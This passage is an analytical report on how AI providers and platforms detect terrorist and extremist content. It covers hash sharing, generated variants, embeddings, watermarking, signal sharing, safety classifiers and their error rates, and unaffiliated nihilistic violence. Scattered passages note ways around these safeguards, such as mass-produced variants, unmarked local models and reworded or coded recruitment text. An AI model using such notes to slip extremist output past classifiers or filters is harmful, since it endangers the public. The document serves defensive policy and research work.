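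Providers can also match some text. GIFCT has a method for hashing the text in PDFs so that similar documents have similar hashes, and a provider could use this method to recognise a manifesto that a user uploads. The provider could also compare a model's output with known manifestos, in case the model reproduces a long passage from its training data or from earlier in the conversation. When a model searches the web, software could check each address against the hashed URLs before opening the page.

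Developers could use the same hashes to remove known files from training data, but may not want to remove everything. Google told eSafety that, apart from certain categories such as child abuse material, it leaves some harmful content in so that its models can recognise new examples.

To use GIFCT's database, a provider must join GIFCT, sign the agreement and connect its systems. Providers that have not joined, which appear to include OpenAI, would have to rely on another source, such as Tech Against Terrorism's list.

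Even a provider with full access to a shared hash database could not use it to recognise a speech that its model had just written, because there is no earlier copy and exact matching fails if any of the wording changes. If the user posts the speech or a generated image elsewhere, platforms can recognise later copies once someone has reviewed and hashed it. The provider could speed this up by hashing harmful images that its model produced and sharing the hashes, but GIFCT would first have to accept material with no known extremist producer.

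### The problem of generated variants

Hashing saves work because people repost the same files. In the first days after the Christchurch attack, Facebook identified about 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It had 1.5 million uploads to remove, an average of roughly 1,900 per version, so a reviewer's decision on one version could apply to many posts.

People were therefore making altered copies well before image generators were widely available, and the database accounts for this by storing many hashes for one event. It has 90,772 for the Christchurch attack and 119,764 for the filmed killing of one person in Udaipur, India, in 2022. But if every upload were different enough to need its own hash, the stored hashes would not help platforms identify new uploads.

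Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, told WIRED magazine in November 2023 that if terrorists used generative AI to manipulate images at scale, it "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution", as The Jerusalem Post reported. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* describes how someone might turn a single image or video into thousands of variants, or rework old propaganda so that platforms no longer recognise it.

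The evidence at the time showed something more modest. Tech Against Terrorism had archived over 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces online. Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* gives four examples of how extremists were using the technology:

- A pro-ISIS group published a guide to using ChatGPT securely.
- An ISIS supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a leader's message with an AI tool.
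- A pro-al-Qaeda outlet based posters on images that were probably AI-generated.
- A messaging channel shared racist and pro-Nazi images that were allegedly made with an ordinary phone app.

None of these examples involves mass-producing variants to evade hashing, and the organisation called them "tentative experimentation". *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (Wells, 2024) also found relatively few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI.

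The volume then grew quickly. By June 2024, Hadley's team had archived tens of thousands of AI-generated images from far-right extremists alone, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Neo-Nazis and AI* (2024). New images of this kind add material that nobody has reviewed yet. This is a different problem for hashing from the one Hadley raised, because platforms can still recognise old files. Hashing can also help with any new images that become popular enough for people to repost.

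There is little public evidence on whether variants have since become a serious problem. The count of distinct items did not rise in 2025, which suggests that members were not finding and hashing large numbers of variants, but companies may be catching them by other means. Google told eSafety that YouTube used exact hashes for known terrorist material and relied on machine-learning classifiers to find altered versions. A fall in the number of matches per hash would be an early sign that Hadley was right, but GIFCT reports how many hashes the database contains and not how many matches they produce each year. The lack of an observed flood in the early samples is not very reassuring, because image and video generators have become much cheaper and better since 2023.

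### Searching by meaning

One proposed way around the problem is to compare the meanings of texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A provider could compute embeddings for known manifestos and speeches and for each new output, then flag any output whose embedding is close to that of a known text. This could catch a reworded or translated passage that shares no sentence with the original. Tech Against Terrorism has proposed exploring detection based on what it calls "semantic understanding of content".

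The drawback of comparing embeddings is that a close match shows only that two texts are about similar things, whereas matching cryptographic hashes show that two files are almost certainly identical. A scholar's summary of a manifesto is close to the manifesto, and so is a point-by-point rebuttal. A provider that blocked everything above some level of similarity would block many of the people who study extremism. It could instead use the search to choose outputs for closer inspection, but a reviewer or a classifier would still have to judge them.

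Sharing embeddings between companies would be harder than sharing hashes. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so companies would have to agree on one model and recompute every embedding when they replaced it. Compatibility has been a problem even for video hashes, and the Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights child sexual exploitation online, helped develop a system that lets companies with different video hashes match against the same database of abuse material. Embeddings also reveal more than hashes do, since researchers have shown that much of a short text can often be reconstructed from its embedding. A shared collection could therefore leak the propaganda it was meant to suppress or, if it included users' conversations, what those users had written.

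### Marking what models produce

A provider can also mark its model's output so that software can identify it later. Google told eSafety that Gemini used a tool called SynthID for this. SynthID adds an invisible signal to the pixels of images. In text, it slightly adjusts the probabilities with which the model chooses words, which creates a pattern that Google can test for but readers cannot see.

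Such a mark shows where content came from but not whether it is terrorist, so a holiday picture and a recruitment poster from the same model would carry the same kind of mark. Once a platform has decided that a poster breaks its rules, it could use the mark to identify the provider and report that the provider's safeguards had failed. The provider could then look for similar requests. At the moment, the person best placed to link a poster to a model is often a researcher who happens to recognise the model's style.

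The main weakness of marks is that not all AI images carry them. Google's mark does not help identify images from a model that has no marking system, and someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can usually leave out the marking step. A missing mark therefore does not show whether AI made an image. Extremists who take precautions are also the most likely to choose tools that don't add marks.

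### Sharing signals about accounts

Companies could instead warn each other about users. This suits new material better than any form of matching because it does not depend on recognising the text. If a provider banned someone for repeatedly requesting recruitment speeches, it could pass their email address or username to a social media company, which could check for a related account.

GIFCT's database is built to avoid this kind of exchange. Google told eSafety that GIFCT had no process for members to share "specific account details". GIFCT later moved some way towards closer cooperation in 2025, when it updated the non-disclosure agreement that covers information-sharing. GIFCT (2026) says the update lets investigators at member companies do more within legal limits.

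The closest precedent is Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition launched in August 2023 to help companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. The *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report* explains that abusers often work across several platforms, so one company may see only a fragment of the harm. Extremist recruiters move between services similarly.

Companies shared nearly a million signals through Lantern in 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). Only about 5,000 of them (half a percent) related to AI, but that was 17 times as many as in 2024, and it shows that companies can include AI in an existing programme without building a separate one. Since Lantern's launch, its signals have contributed to action against about 165,000 accounts. In one case, Meta shared signals from an investigation into payments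 for abuse material, which helped the payments company Block identify a network of 18 accounts on its Cash App service and helped Microsoft act against several Xbox accounts. Police later made arrests.

A version of Lantern for terrorism would carry greater risks. Companies broadly agree on what child sexual abuse is, but they disagree about which groups are terrorist. If one provider misread a novelist's request or followed a political designation, the user might lose accounts on several services. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that publicity about the programme could lead governments to press companies for user information. That pressure would probably be stronger for terrorism, and chatbot conversations often contain more private detail than public posts.

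A terrorism programme could reduce these risks by accepting only signals that a human investigator has confirmed and that include a short explanation of what the user did. It could also require each company to find a violation of its own rules before acting, as GIFCT members already do with hashes, and to withdraw a signal when the user wins an appeal. These conditions would exclude most single prompts that a classifier flagged, but still let a provider warn others about someone who had spent weeks producing recruitment material and trying to find an audience for it.

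## Classifying text that no one has seen before

To catch a newly written recruitment speech, a provider has to judge the words themselves. Social media companies have long had to do this with new posts, and providers have largely adopted their method. Someone writes a policy, people or models label examples according to it, and a classifier trained on those examples evaluates each new text.

The policy has to be more specific than a definition of terrorism. It might prohibit text that urges readers to join or fund a violent group and allow text that reports or analyses such appeals. The labelled examples then show how to tell the two apart. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark of how language models handle extremist content, labels the line "Brothers, rise up! Join the cause today and fight for our freedom" as "recruitment".

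Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the provider chooses the threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent text. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

A classifier can read the whole conversation as well as the request and the output, and it needs that context to judge a request like "make it angrier". For sensitive subjects, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

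### Two designs

The older design is a classifier trained on fixed categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the rule from thousands of texts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. A recent example is Iris Content Guard, which Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built at the AI company Reflection. They took a language model, removed the last 14 of its 32 layers, and replaced the part that writes text with one that outputs 14 scores, one for each category of harm. They trained it on about 60,000 texts labelled by a panel of language models and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. If Reflection changed its policy, it would have to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

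In the newer design, a language model receives the policy as text each time it classifies something. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free downloadable model of this kind, in October 2025. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. If a new slogan appeared after an attack, a provider could add a sentence about it to the policy and apply the change the same day. Later models with the same design include Mistral's Shieldstral and *SingGuard* (2026), which also handles images. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). GIFCT or Tech Against Terrorism could publish similar policies for terrorist content, which would help small companies that have no specialists.

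The level of detail in a policy strongly affects how many posts a model flags. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave general-purpose models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky in varying detail. With only the names and short descriptions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate. Showing the models past decisions instead of detailed rules worked about as well but cost around three times as much with the leading commercial models. They also tested Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on fixed categories. It reached an F1 score of 0.14 on a random sample of posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. A provider therefore can't rely on a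 fixed-category classifier to apply a terrorism policy pasted into its prompt.

But a model that receives a policy may not follow all of it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions, Google's Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. *LPG* (2026) reports that models which reason freely before giving a verdict tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned in training. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) similarly found that giving models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. They used 300 posts containing slurs, including some slurs used affectionately within the groups they usually insult.

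OpenAI's own results are modest too. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3 percent of texts correctly under several policies at once, a strict test because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer wrong. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better. Such examples are hard to obtain for terrorism, and GIFCT's AI working group lists the need for "complex and sensitive datasets" among the limits of current safeguards.

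The newer design is also harder to tune. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to avoid false flags also makes them miss many real violations. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris's F1 score on users' requests (88.5 against 88.8 percent). But when each model could flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6 percent of harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6 percent. Iris had some advantage, because its developers wrote the benchmark and trained Iris on the policy it applies.

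Providers can use both designs together. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant messages, then a slower reasoning model to review them against a detailed policy. In some product launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing power. The same arrangement would suit extremism, where finding messages on the subject is much easier than telling a recruiter from a historian.

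### Where extremism sits in the taxonomies

Developers usually divide harmful content into a fixed set of categories, and few of these sets have a category for terrorism. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a widely used list of hazards, and Chance and Chang describe how Meta's Llama Guard 3 applies it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each offer filters with their own categories, none of which was specifically for terrorism in 2025. The AIR taxonomy is broader. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng et al., 2024) derives the taxonomy's 314 risk categories from 8 government and 16 company policies.

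Of the platforms' three questions about producer, behaviour and form, the model-safety taxonomies mostly ask only the one about behaviour.

| Taxonomy | Where extremist text falls | Producer | Behaviour | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | Hate, harassment, violence or illicit activity | Not considered | Threatening, inciting, instructing | Text, and images for some categories |
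| MLCommons, as used in Llama Guard 3 | Violent crimes (which include terrorism) or hate | Not considered | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing crimes; dehumanising people | Text |
| Google's Gemini filters | Dangerous content, hate speech or harassment | Not considered | Promoting or enabling harmful acts | Prompts and responses |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Violence (which includes terrorism and violent extremism) or hate | Not considered | Describing or endorsing violence, graded by severity | Text and images |
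| AIR | Violence and extremism | Partly, through support for malicious organised groups | Supporting such groups, celebrating suffering, violent acts | Not considered |
| Iris Content Guard | Violence (which includes terrorism and extremist recruitment) | Not considered | Enabling, threatening, encouraging or glorifying violence | English text |

Classifying terrorism under violent crime or hate leaves gaps. Suppose a model writes a recruitment notice for al-Shabaab that promises a salary, brotherhood and a sense of purpose. If the notice never mentions an attack, it fits poorly in a category about violent crimes, and even less well in one about hate, because it doesn't insult anyone. A platform with a rule against recruiting for listed groups would remove it immediately.

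Iris's policy covers this case by listing extremist recruitment under violence, but the provider could not tell from the score whether Iris had found a recruiter or somebody threatening a neighbour. The provider therefore could not set a lower threshold for terrorism, send those cases to a specialist or count them. The Iris benchmark has the same limitation. At the 5 percent limit on false flags, Iris caught 86.2 percent of 58 violent responses, the lowest share for any of its 14 categories. This figure does not show how well it caught extremist responses.

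Broad categories have advantages, however. They work without a designation list and give developers more examples to train on. A classifier with a separate terrorism category could easily learn to react to group names, because those names would appear in many of the violating examples.

A compromise is to keep extremism as a separate label within a broader category. OpenAI appears to do this internally. Its 2025 technical report counts "extremist/propaganda" as part of hate in one set of results and gives extremism its own row in another. OpenAI's public moderation service does not show developers an extremism label.

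### How well models recognise extremist text

In the most direct recent test, *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist text in Dolma, a public collection of English text for training language models. They gave four models a random sample of 200,000 documents and three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and the others from the researchers J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the British definition, 205 under Schmid's and 301 under Berger's, which is about hostility between an in-group and an out-group. The older Llama 3.3 was inconsistent, flagging more documents under Berger's definition alone than when asked whether a document met any of the three.

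A second model, GPT-4o mini, then checked the flagged documents. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had classified as extremist, 10 for each definition. She agreed that 10 of the 30 were extremist. Six were hate speech without extremist narratives, and 4 were news articles about extremism or terrorism. Most of the rest were violent or highly partisan, or depended on local politics that she could not judge without more context. The British definition was the most accurate, with 5 correct out of 10, and Berger's was the least accurate, with 2.

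With only 30 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The study also had no good way to estimate how much extremist text the models had missed. None of the 30 documents contained jihadist narratives, possibly because platforms had already removed such material under their designation lists. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models recognise ISIS propaganda.

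A check on real chatbot conversations gave a somewhat better result. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to label users' messages. Two researchers reviewed all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82 (62 percent). Violent thoughts are not the same as extremism, but a provider looking for people at risk of carrying out an attack would want to find both.

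Classification is difficult partly because people disagree about the right label. For *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues collected about 7,800 far-right, jihadist and other radical posts in English, French and Arabic. A contractor labelled them for how radical they were and how strongly they called for action. Two trained linguists then relabelled the French posts and many of the English ones. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the level of radicalisation was 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English, and for calls to action in English it was 0.13.

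This disagreement limits what an accuracy score can show. A French classifier trained on the contractor's labels had an F1 score of about 66 percent when tested against the same contractor's labels, but only 50 to 53 percent against labels that combined several annotators' judgements. The classifier had learned the contractor's reading of the policy, so a provider that trained on those labels would in effect adopt it.

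Some datasets also contain very few examples of the most serious material. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), three raters sorted 839 quotes by whether the speaker seemed centrist, extremist or terrorist. Only 28 ended up in the terrorist group, so a test on a fifth of the data would include about six.

### Coded language

Extremists often use words that outsiders do not understand. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied such words using 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. They asked seven language models whether particular words were in-group language and compared the answers with experts' labels for 3,050 words from each forum. The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 64.4 percent for Stormfront and 80.0 percent for Incels. In a pilot, the experts' agreement with one of the researchers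 was much higher than in the French and English study, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79, but the question was narrower because they were judging words rather than whole posts.

Misreading one term can change the meaning of a message. On the Incels forum, "going ER" means committing a mass murder like that of Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014. Llama 3.3 translated it as experiencing "extreme emotional distress or rage". A classifier that made the same mistake might treat a threat as a request for emotional support.

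Context helped the models explain words more than it helped them spot coded language. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms with no context and 90.3 percent with ten example posts. When the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language, adding posts made most of them catch more coded words but also mislabel more ordinary ones. A provider could keep a glossary of current terms and give the classifier the relevant entries when one of those terms appears. The glossary would need regular updates because these vocabularies change quickly.

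Training on extremist forums also helps models detect radical content. De Kock and colleagues trained a smaller model on the forum posts, and it then did better on data from the study by Riabi and colleagues, even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology. This creates a trade-off for developers, who often remove toxic text from training data so that their models will not reproduce it.

### Arabic and other less-served languages

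Results in Arabic depend heavily on the test. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams classified Arabic requests to language models, including some in dialect. The best F1 score was 0.984 for separating safe from unsafe requests and 0.790 for identifying the type of harm. These are good results, but none of the seven types of harm was extremism, and about half of the requests in the main test were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

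Classifiers do worse on Arabic than on English, French or German. In the study by Riabi and colleagues, a classifier for calls to action scored about 65 percent in English and 66 percent in French, but 59 percent in Arabic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many human reviewers, helped by the best available classifiers, Twitter would have needed to prevent most exposure to hate speech. About 1,000 would have been enough for German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar reduction, both because there were more Arabic tweets and because the classifiers performed worse on them.

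OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, including Arabic and Swahili, but they come from a general knowledge exam and do not measure how well the model classifies text. Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris only in English. A provider that relied on these results would know very little about how its classifier handled a recruitment speech in Arabic, let alone in Somali.

### News, quotation and counter-speech

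Classifiers often flag text by people who report on extremism or argue against it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, with more than five million queries. The services wrongly flagged counter-speech, which criticises or answers hate, as well as harmless content about Muslim, Jewish and Black people. They also missed hate expressed in coded messages instead of explicit terms. Even an unsophisticated recruiter could therefore get past the filter by changing a few words, while a Muslim user's question about a news story might be blocked.

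Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Twitter data, where classifiers gave high scores to tweets that quoted or mentioned hate and to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These mistakes could be more common with chatbots, because users often ask them to summarize or translate somebody else's text.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If violations are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier will flag more permitted outputs than violating ones.

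Suppose users and a model exchange one billion messages, of which 10,000 violate the provider's rules on terrorism. A classifier catches 95 percent of the violations, or 9,500 messages, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1,000,000 messages. Only about one flag in 106 is correct.

The example assumes 1 violation per 100,000 messages. Real violation rates for terrorism are not public, but estimates for related problems give a sense of scale. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 25 of every 100,000 tweets were violent hate speech. If terrorist violations were as common as OpenAI's estimate for harassment, about 7.6 percent of the messages flagged by the example's classifier would be real violations.

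The assumed rate of false flags is also optimistic. Majumdar and colleagues report detailed results for four models on a random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7 percent of which broke the rules. Only 31 to 55 percent of the posts each model flagged actually broke the rules. Those figures imply that the models wrongly flagged between 1.5 and 3.6 percent of harmless posts, at least 15 times the rate in the example. Iris flagged 11.6 percent of safe requests at its default threshold, although many of those requests were deliberately borderline. A provider can reduce false flags by choosing a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more violations.

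The harm from false flags depends on how the provider responds to them. If it blocks each flagged message, it will wrongly block one harmless message in a thousand. That may be tolerable overall, but the mistakes will fall mainly on people who study, report on or have fled from extremist groups. Automatically banning flagged users would be far worse, since the provider could ban up to a million innocent people to catch at most 9,500 violators.

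At one minute per flag, human review of every flag would take about 16,800 hours, or a day's work for 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can start with the highest scores. This worked reasonably well for hate speech on Twitter, where half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of tweets by score, but 3.2 percent of a billion messages would still leave 32 million to review.

A second classifier can reduce the work of human reviewers. Suppose a slower model checks the flags and keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the false ones. About 18,500 flags would remain, 46 percent of them correct, and 39 people could review them in a day. But this assumes that the second model does not repeat the first model's mistakes. The documents that Mattheis read had already passed two models, and she still rejected two thirds of them.

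Looking at whole conversations or accounts can help much more. OpenAI, for instance, has automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. Suppose the billion messages in the example come from 50 million users who send or receive 20 each, and that 1,000 of these users account for all the violations, with ten each. If the provider looks only at accounts with at least three flags, it will select nearly all of the 1,000 violators. If false flags fall at random, it will also select only about 56 innocent users, so roughly 95 percent of the selected accounts will belong to violators.

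Some users draw false flags more often than others. A student writing a thesis on ISIS, for example, may trigger the classifier in every conversation. If just one user in 10,000 is like this student, another 5,000 innocent accounts reach three flags, and the share of correct selections drops from 95 percent to about 17 percent. The rule also misses anyone who asks for a single speech and then leaves. Repeated flags should therefore lead a person to read the conversations rather than trigger an automatic ban.

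## Violence without an organisation behind it

A classifier can judge a text without knowing who wrote it, but most terrorism policies start with organisations. Many recent attackers, including those in Norway in 2011 and Christchurch in 2019, belonged to none. Their attacks are examples of unaffiliated extremism: violence, or advocacy of violence, with no formal organisation behind it, often with a mixed or unclear ideology. Criteria based on who produced the content work badly here even when a group exists for a while, because small groups can form and dissolve faster than governments act. Britain banned the neo-Nazi group Feuerkrieg Division in 2020, after it had disbanded.

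### The main forms

Accelerationists want to use violence to hasten the collapse of society so that a new order, usually a white supremacist one, can replace it. They encourage sympathisers to act alone. The American white supremacist Louis Beam promoted this approach decades ago as "leaderless resistance", and Abu Musab al-Suri, a strategist linked to al-Qaeda, developed a jihadist version.

Other attackers imitate a particular predecessor. New Zealand's official inquiry showed that the Christchurch attacker had modelled his preparations on those of the Norwegian attacker. Later in 2019, a gunman who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited the Christchurch manifesto as his inspiration. The earlier attackers influenced the later ones through documents, and no organisation connected them.

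Some attackers assemble a personal ideology from several sources. Canada's security service describes a "personalized narrative" that extremists build from books, videos, music and online discussions. GIFCT's AI working group says that some of these mixtures now include cybercrime, child exploitation or violence for its own sake.

Violence for its own sake, or for fame, is the hardest kind to fit into a terrorism policy. *Beyond Extremism* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, describes the True Crime Community (TCC), a loose online fandom that celebrates mass killers whatever their cause. Its members discuss Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in 2015, but they talk more about details such as his haircut than about his neo-Nazi beliefs. They rarely tell anyone to commit an attack, and many say on their profiles that they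 do not condone violence.

ISD nevertheless links at least 15 school shootings or plots since January 2024 to the TCC. In December 2026, ISD reported a surge of school attacks across 15 countries that autumn and said the community was fuelling the violence. These links do not show how many of the attackers would have been violent anyway, since people who already fantasise about killing may seek out the fandom. Some attackers are very young. GNET, GIFCT's academic research arm, has covered a 13-year-old's stabbing attack at a middle school near Bergamo, Italy, in March 2026. Its *Posts tagged with 'Nihilistic Violent Extremism'* includes another Italian school attack by a 13-year-old, in September.

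### Terrorgram and 764

Terrorgram was a network of white supremacist channels on the messaging app Telegram. ISD's researchers collected more than a million messages sent in 208 channels between 2016 and 2020. The channels glorified terrorism and called for violence but had no formal tie to a particular group. A smaller set of people within the network published propaganda under the name Terrorgram Collective.

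The Collective had a name, leaders and publications, so governments could list it, but they took years. Britain banned it in April 2024, almost three years after GIFCT published ISD's analysis of the wider network. The US State Department made it a Specially Designated Global Terrorist in January 2025 and linked it to several attacks and plots, including a 2022 shooting outside an LGBTQ bar in Bratislava. Australia listed it in June 2025 and Canada in December.

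Under Meta's policy, the American listing put the Collective in Tier 1. This helps moderators with its branded publications, but most of what circulated on Terrorgram was anonymous and unbranded.

764 emerged in 2021 from the Com, a set of online communities involved in hacking, extortion and hoax emergency calls. Its members coerce children into producing sexual images or harming themselves. Some groups in the network require recruits to commit violence, extortion or property damage before joining. ISD attributes three stabbing sprees in Europe to an affiliated group called No Lives Matter and reports four recent plots and attacks in the United States. Between 2020 and 2025, police in 28 countries arrested more than 200 people linked to the network.

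Canada listed the violent network 764 as a terrorist entity in December 2025, about four years after it emerged. *Distinctive Hallmarks* (Nocte, 2026) cites the listing as an example of how concern about nihilistic violence is changing government policy. Canada listed another violent network, Maniac Murder Cult, in the same month (Sivignon, 2026, *Escape The Void*).

ISD advises platforms against treating networks like 764 as new dangerous organisations. Some members keep dozens or even hundreds of fake accounts in reserve, and the groups set up backup channels so they can regroup after a takedown. ISD probably underestimates how useful a list of dangerous organisations would be against 764, which has a name, entry requirements and its own propaganda. But a list would do little against the TCC, which has no hierarchy and no formal members.

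### The dispute over "nihilistic violent extremism"

In 2025, the FBI and the US Justice Department began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE). Federal court filings apply it to people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that stem mainly from hatred of society at large. These people try to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos.

ISD defines a similar term, nihilistic violence, differently, as violence with no ideological motive that comes from a misanthropic view of the world. A neo-Nazi accelerationist could fit the American definition because he wants society to collapse, but not ISD's, because he has an ideology. A teenager who attacks a school to become famous could fit only ISD's definition, because he may have no goal for society.

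The choice of term affects how governments count and respond to attacks. If prosecutors label neo-Nazi accelerationists as nihilists, official figures may understate far-right violence. ISD is concerned instead that the word "extremism" encourages governments and companies to reuse programmes designed to change people's ideology. It found that members of the Com network hardly discuss ideology in private and may use it in their manifestos mainly as branding, but it acknowledges that individual members can have sincere ideological beliefs.

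Canada's Criminal Code defines terrorist activity mostly through acts with a political, religious or ideological purpose. If ISD is right about 764, the Canadian listing stretches that definition. ISD's *Terror without ideology* asks whether governments should call such attacks terrorism. A model provider can avoid much of this argument, because it can refuse to write a call for mass murder without deciding whether the murders would count as terrorism.

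### Three proposals from 2021

GIFCT commissioned several papers on how its database could cover more than the UN list. Three of the proposals in its 2021 report differ in ways that matter for AI.

Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, two terrorism researchers, sorted content into four tiers by severity:

- Tier one depicts or coordinates terrorist or extremist violence.
- Tier two calls for such violence or glorifies it.
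- Tier three promotes a terrorist or extremist ideology without calling for violence.
- Tier four is hateful or dehumanising but does not promote a wider extremist ideology or explicitly call for violence.

Content in the top two tiers could enter the database even if nobody knew who had made it. Byman and Meserole cite an anonymous manifesto that defends white supremacy and urges violence. Content in the lower two tiers would need a clear link to a designated group or person. Byman and Meserole therefore wanted a longer designation list, which would draw on democratic governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

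They thought moderators would sometimes need this list in tier two as well. A post calling for violence against a private individual would qualify if it came from a known violent group, but not if it came from an angry neighbour.

Jacob Davey and colleagues, most of them at ISD, proposed a grid instead of a scale. They classified content as inspirational (reinforcing an extremist mindset), ideological (arguing for an extremist worldview) or instructional, and then by whether it was violent and whether a group had produced it, which gives 12 boxes. They developed the grid by studying five sets of material, including an archive kept by ISIS supporters, evidence from the Christchurch inquiry and Terrorgram.

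The largest category on Terrorgram was inspirational material that was neither violent nor made by a group. It included racist memes and music, but also photographs and classical art, sometimes with slogans added. Davey and colleagues compared their grid with the rules of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and found that the rules covered most violent material and most group material but largely missed this category.

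They suggested that platforms could flag such material and look at who was sharing it, because removing all of it would also remove a great deal of legitimate speech. Platforms would then treat an academic group discussing a far-right philosopher's book differently from a group using the same book to promote ethno-nationalism.

*Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* (Risius, Blasiak and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether something is terrorist with four levels: partisanship, fringe, violent extremism and terrorism. A platform would assign a level using cues about what people believe, what they do and how their group behaves. For example, belief in the in-group's superiority points to the fringe level, systematic dehumanisation of opponents points to violent extremism, and endorsing physical violence points to terrorism. Each platform would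 choose the level at which it acts and disclose its choice.

Platforms could also give a cue less weight where the behaviour was normal locally, but contributors to the paper disagreed about how far this should go. Some would let a platform reclassify dehumanising language about gay people as partisan in a country where church leaders and politicians commonly use it, provided the platform was open about doing so. Another contributor, the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, opposed ever giving dehumanisation less weight because it was normal locally.

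The matrix has columns for right-wing, left-wing, religious, separatist and single-issue causes. None of them suits a teenager who admires killers of every ideology.

### What GIFCT adopted

GIFCT accepted the principle behind all three proposals, that some content should qualify for the database even if its producer is not on a list, but applied it narrowly, adding categories such as attackers' manifestos. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the expansion would also use more lists, drawing on those from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to add material from groups such as the Proud Boys.

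GIFCT did not adopt Byman and Meserole's tiers, Davey and colleagues' grid or the levels in the Dynamic Matrix, and it did not start flagging non-violent material. In 2021 it said it lacked the capacity to maintain its own global designation list, and its current account of the database does not mention one.

GIFCT's 2022 behavioural criteria fit nihilistic violence poorly because they require a group or movement that promotes hatred based on a protected characteristic. GIFCT also considered attackers' motives when it chose which manifestos to include. A manifesto by someone who hates everyone equally would probably fail this test, although it could still qualify under the separate rule for attacks that trigger GIFCT's incident response.

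GIFCT has since paid more attention to the problem. It reports that nihilistic violent extremism became a key focus of its 2025 working group on young people, and that the group's discussions led to ISD's paper. ISD recommends that platforms assess threats by behaviour, regardless of ideology.

### One essay under five sets of criteria

Suppose a chatbot user asks for an essay that praises a past attacker and calls for more attacks. The finished essay is unsigned, names no group and contains no recognisable slogan.

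| Criteria | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of designated groups | Missed | No listed group produced it |
| GIFCT's database | Missed | It is not an attacker's manifesto or a branded publication |
| Byman and Meserole | Caught, in tier two | It glorifies extremist violence and calls for more |
| Davey and colleagues | Caught, as violent inspirational material from no group | It encourages copycat attacks |
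| Risius and colleagues | Probably caught, as violent extremism or terrorism | It endorses physical violence |

A list that includes individuals can still help. If the attacker is on it, a company that bans praise for listed people could act on the essay because of its subject, even though the essay's producer is unknown.

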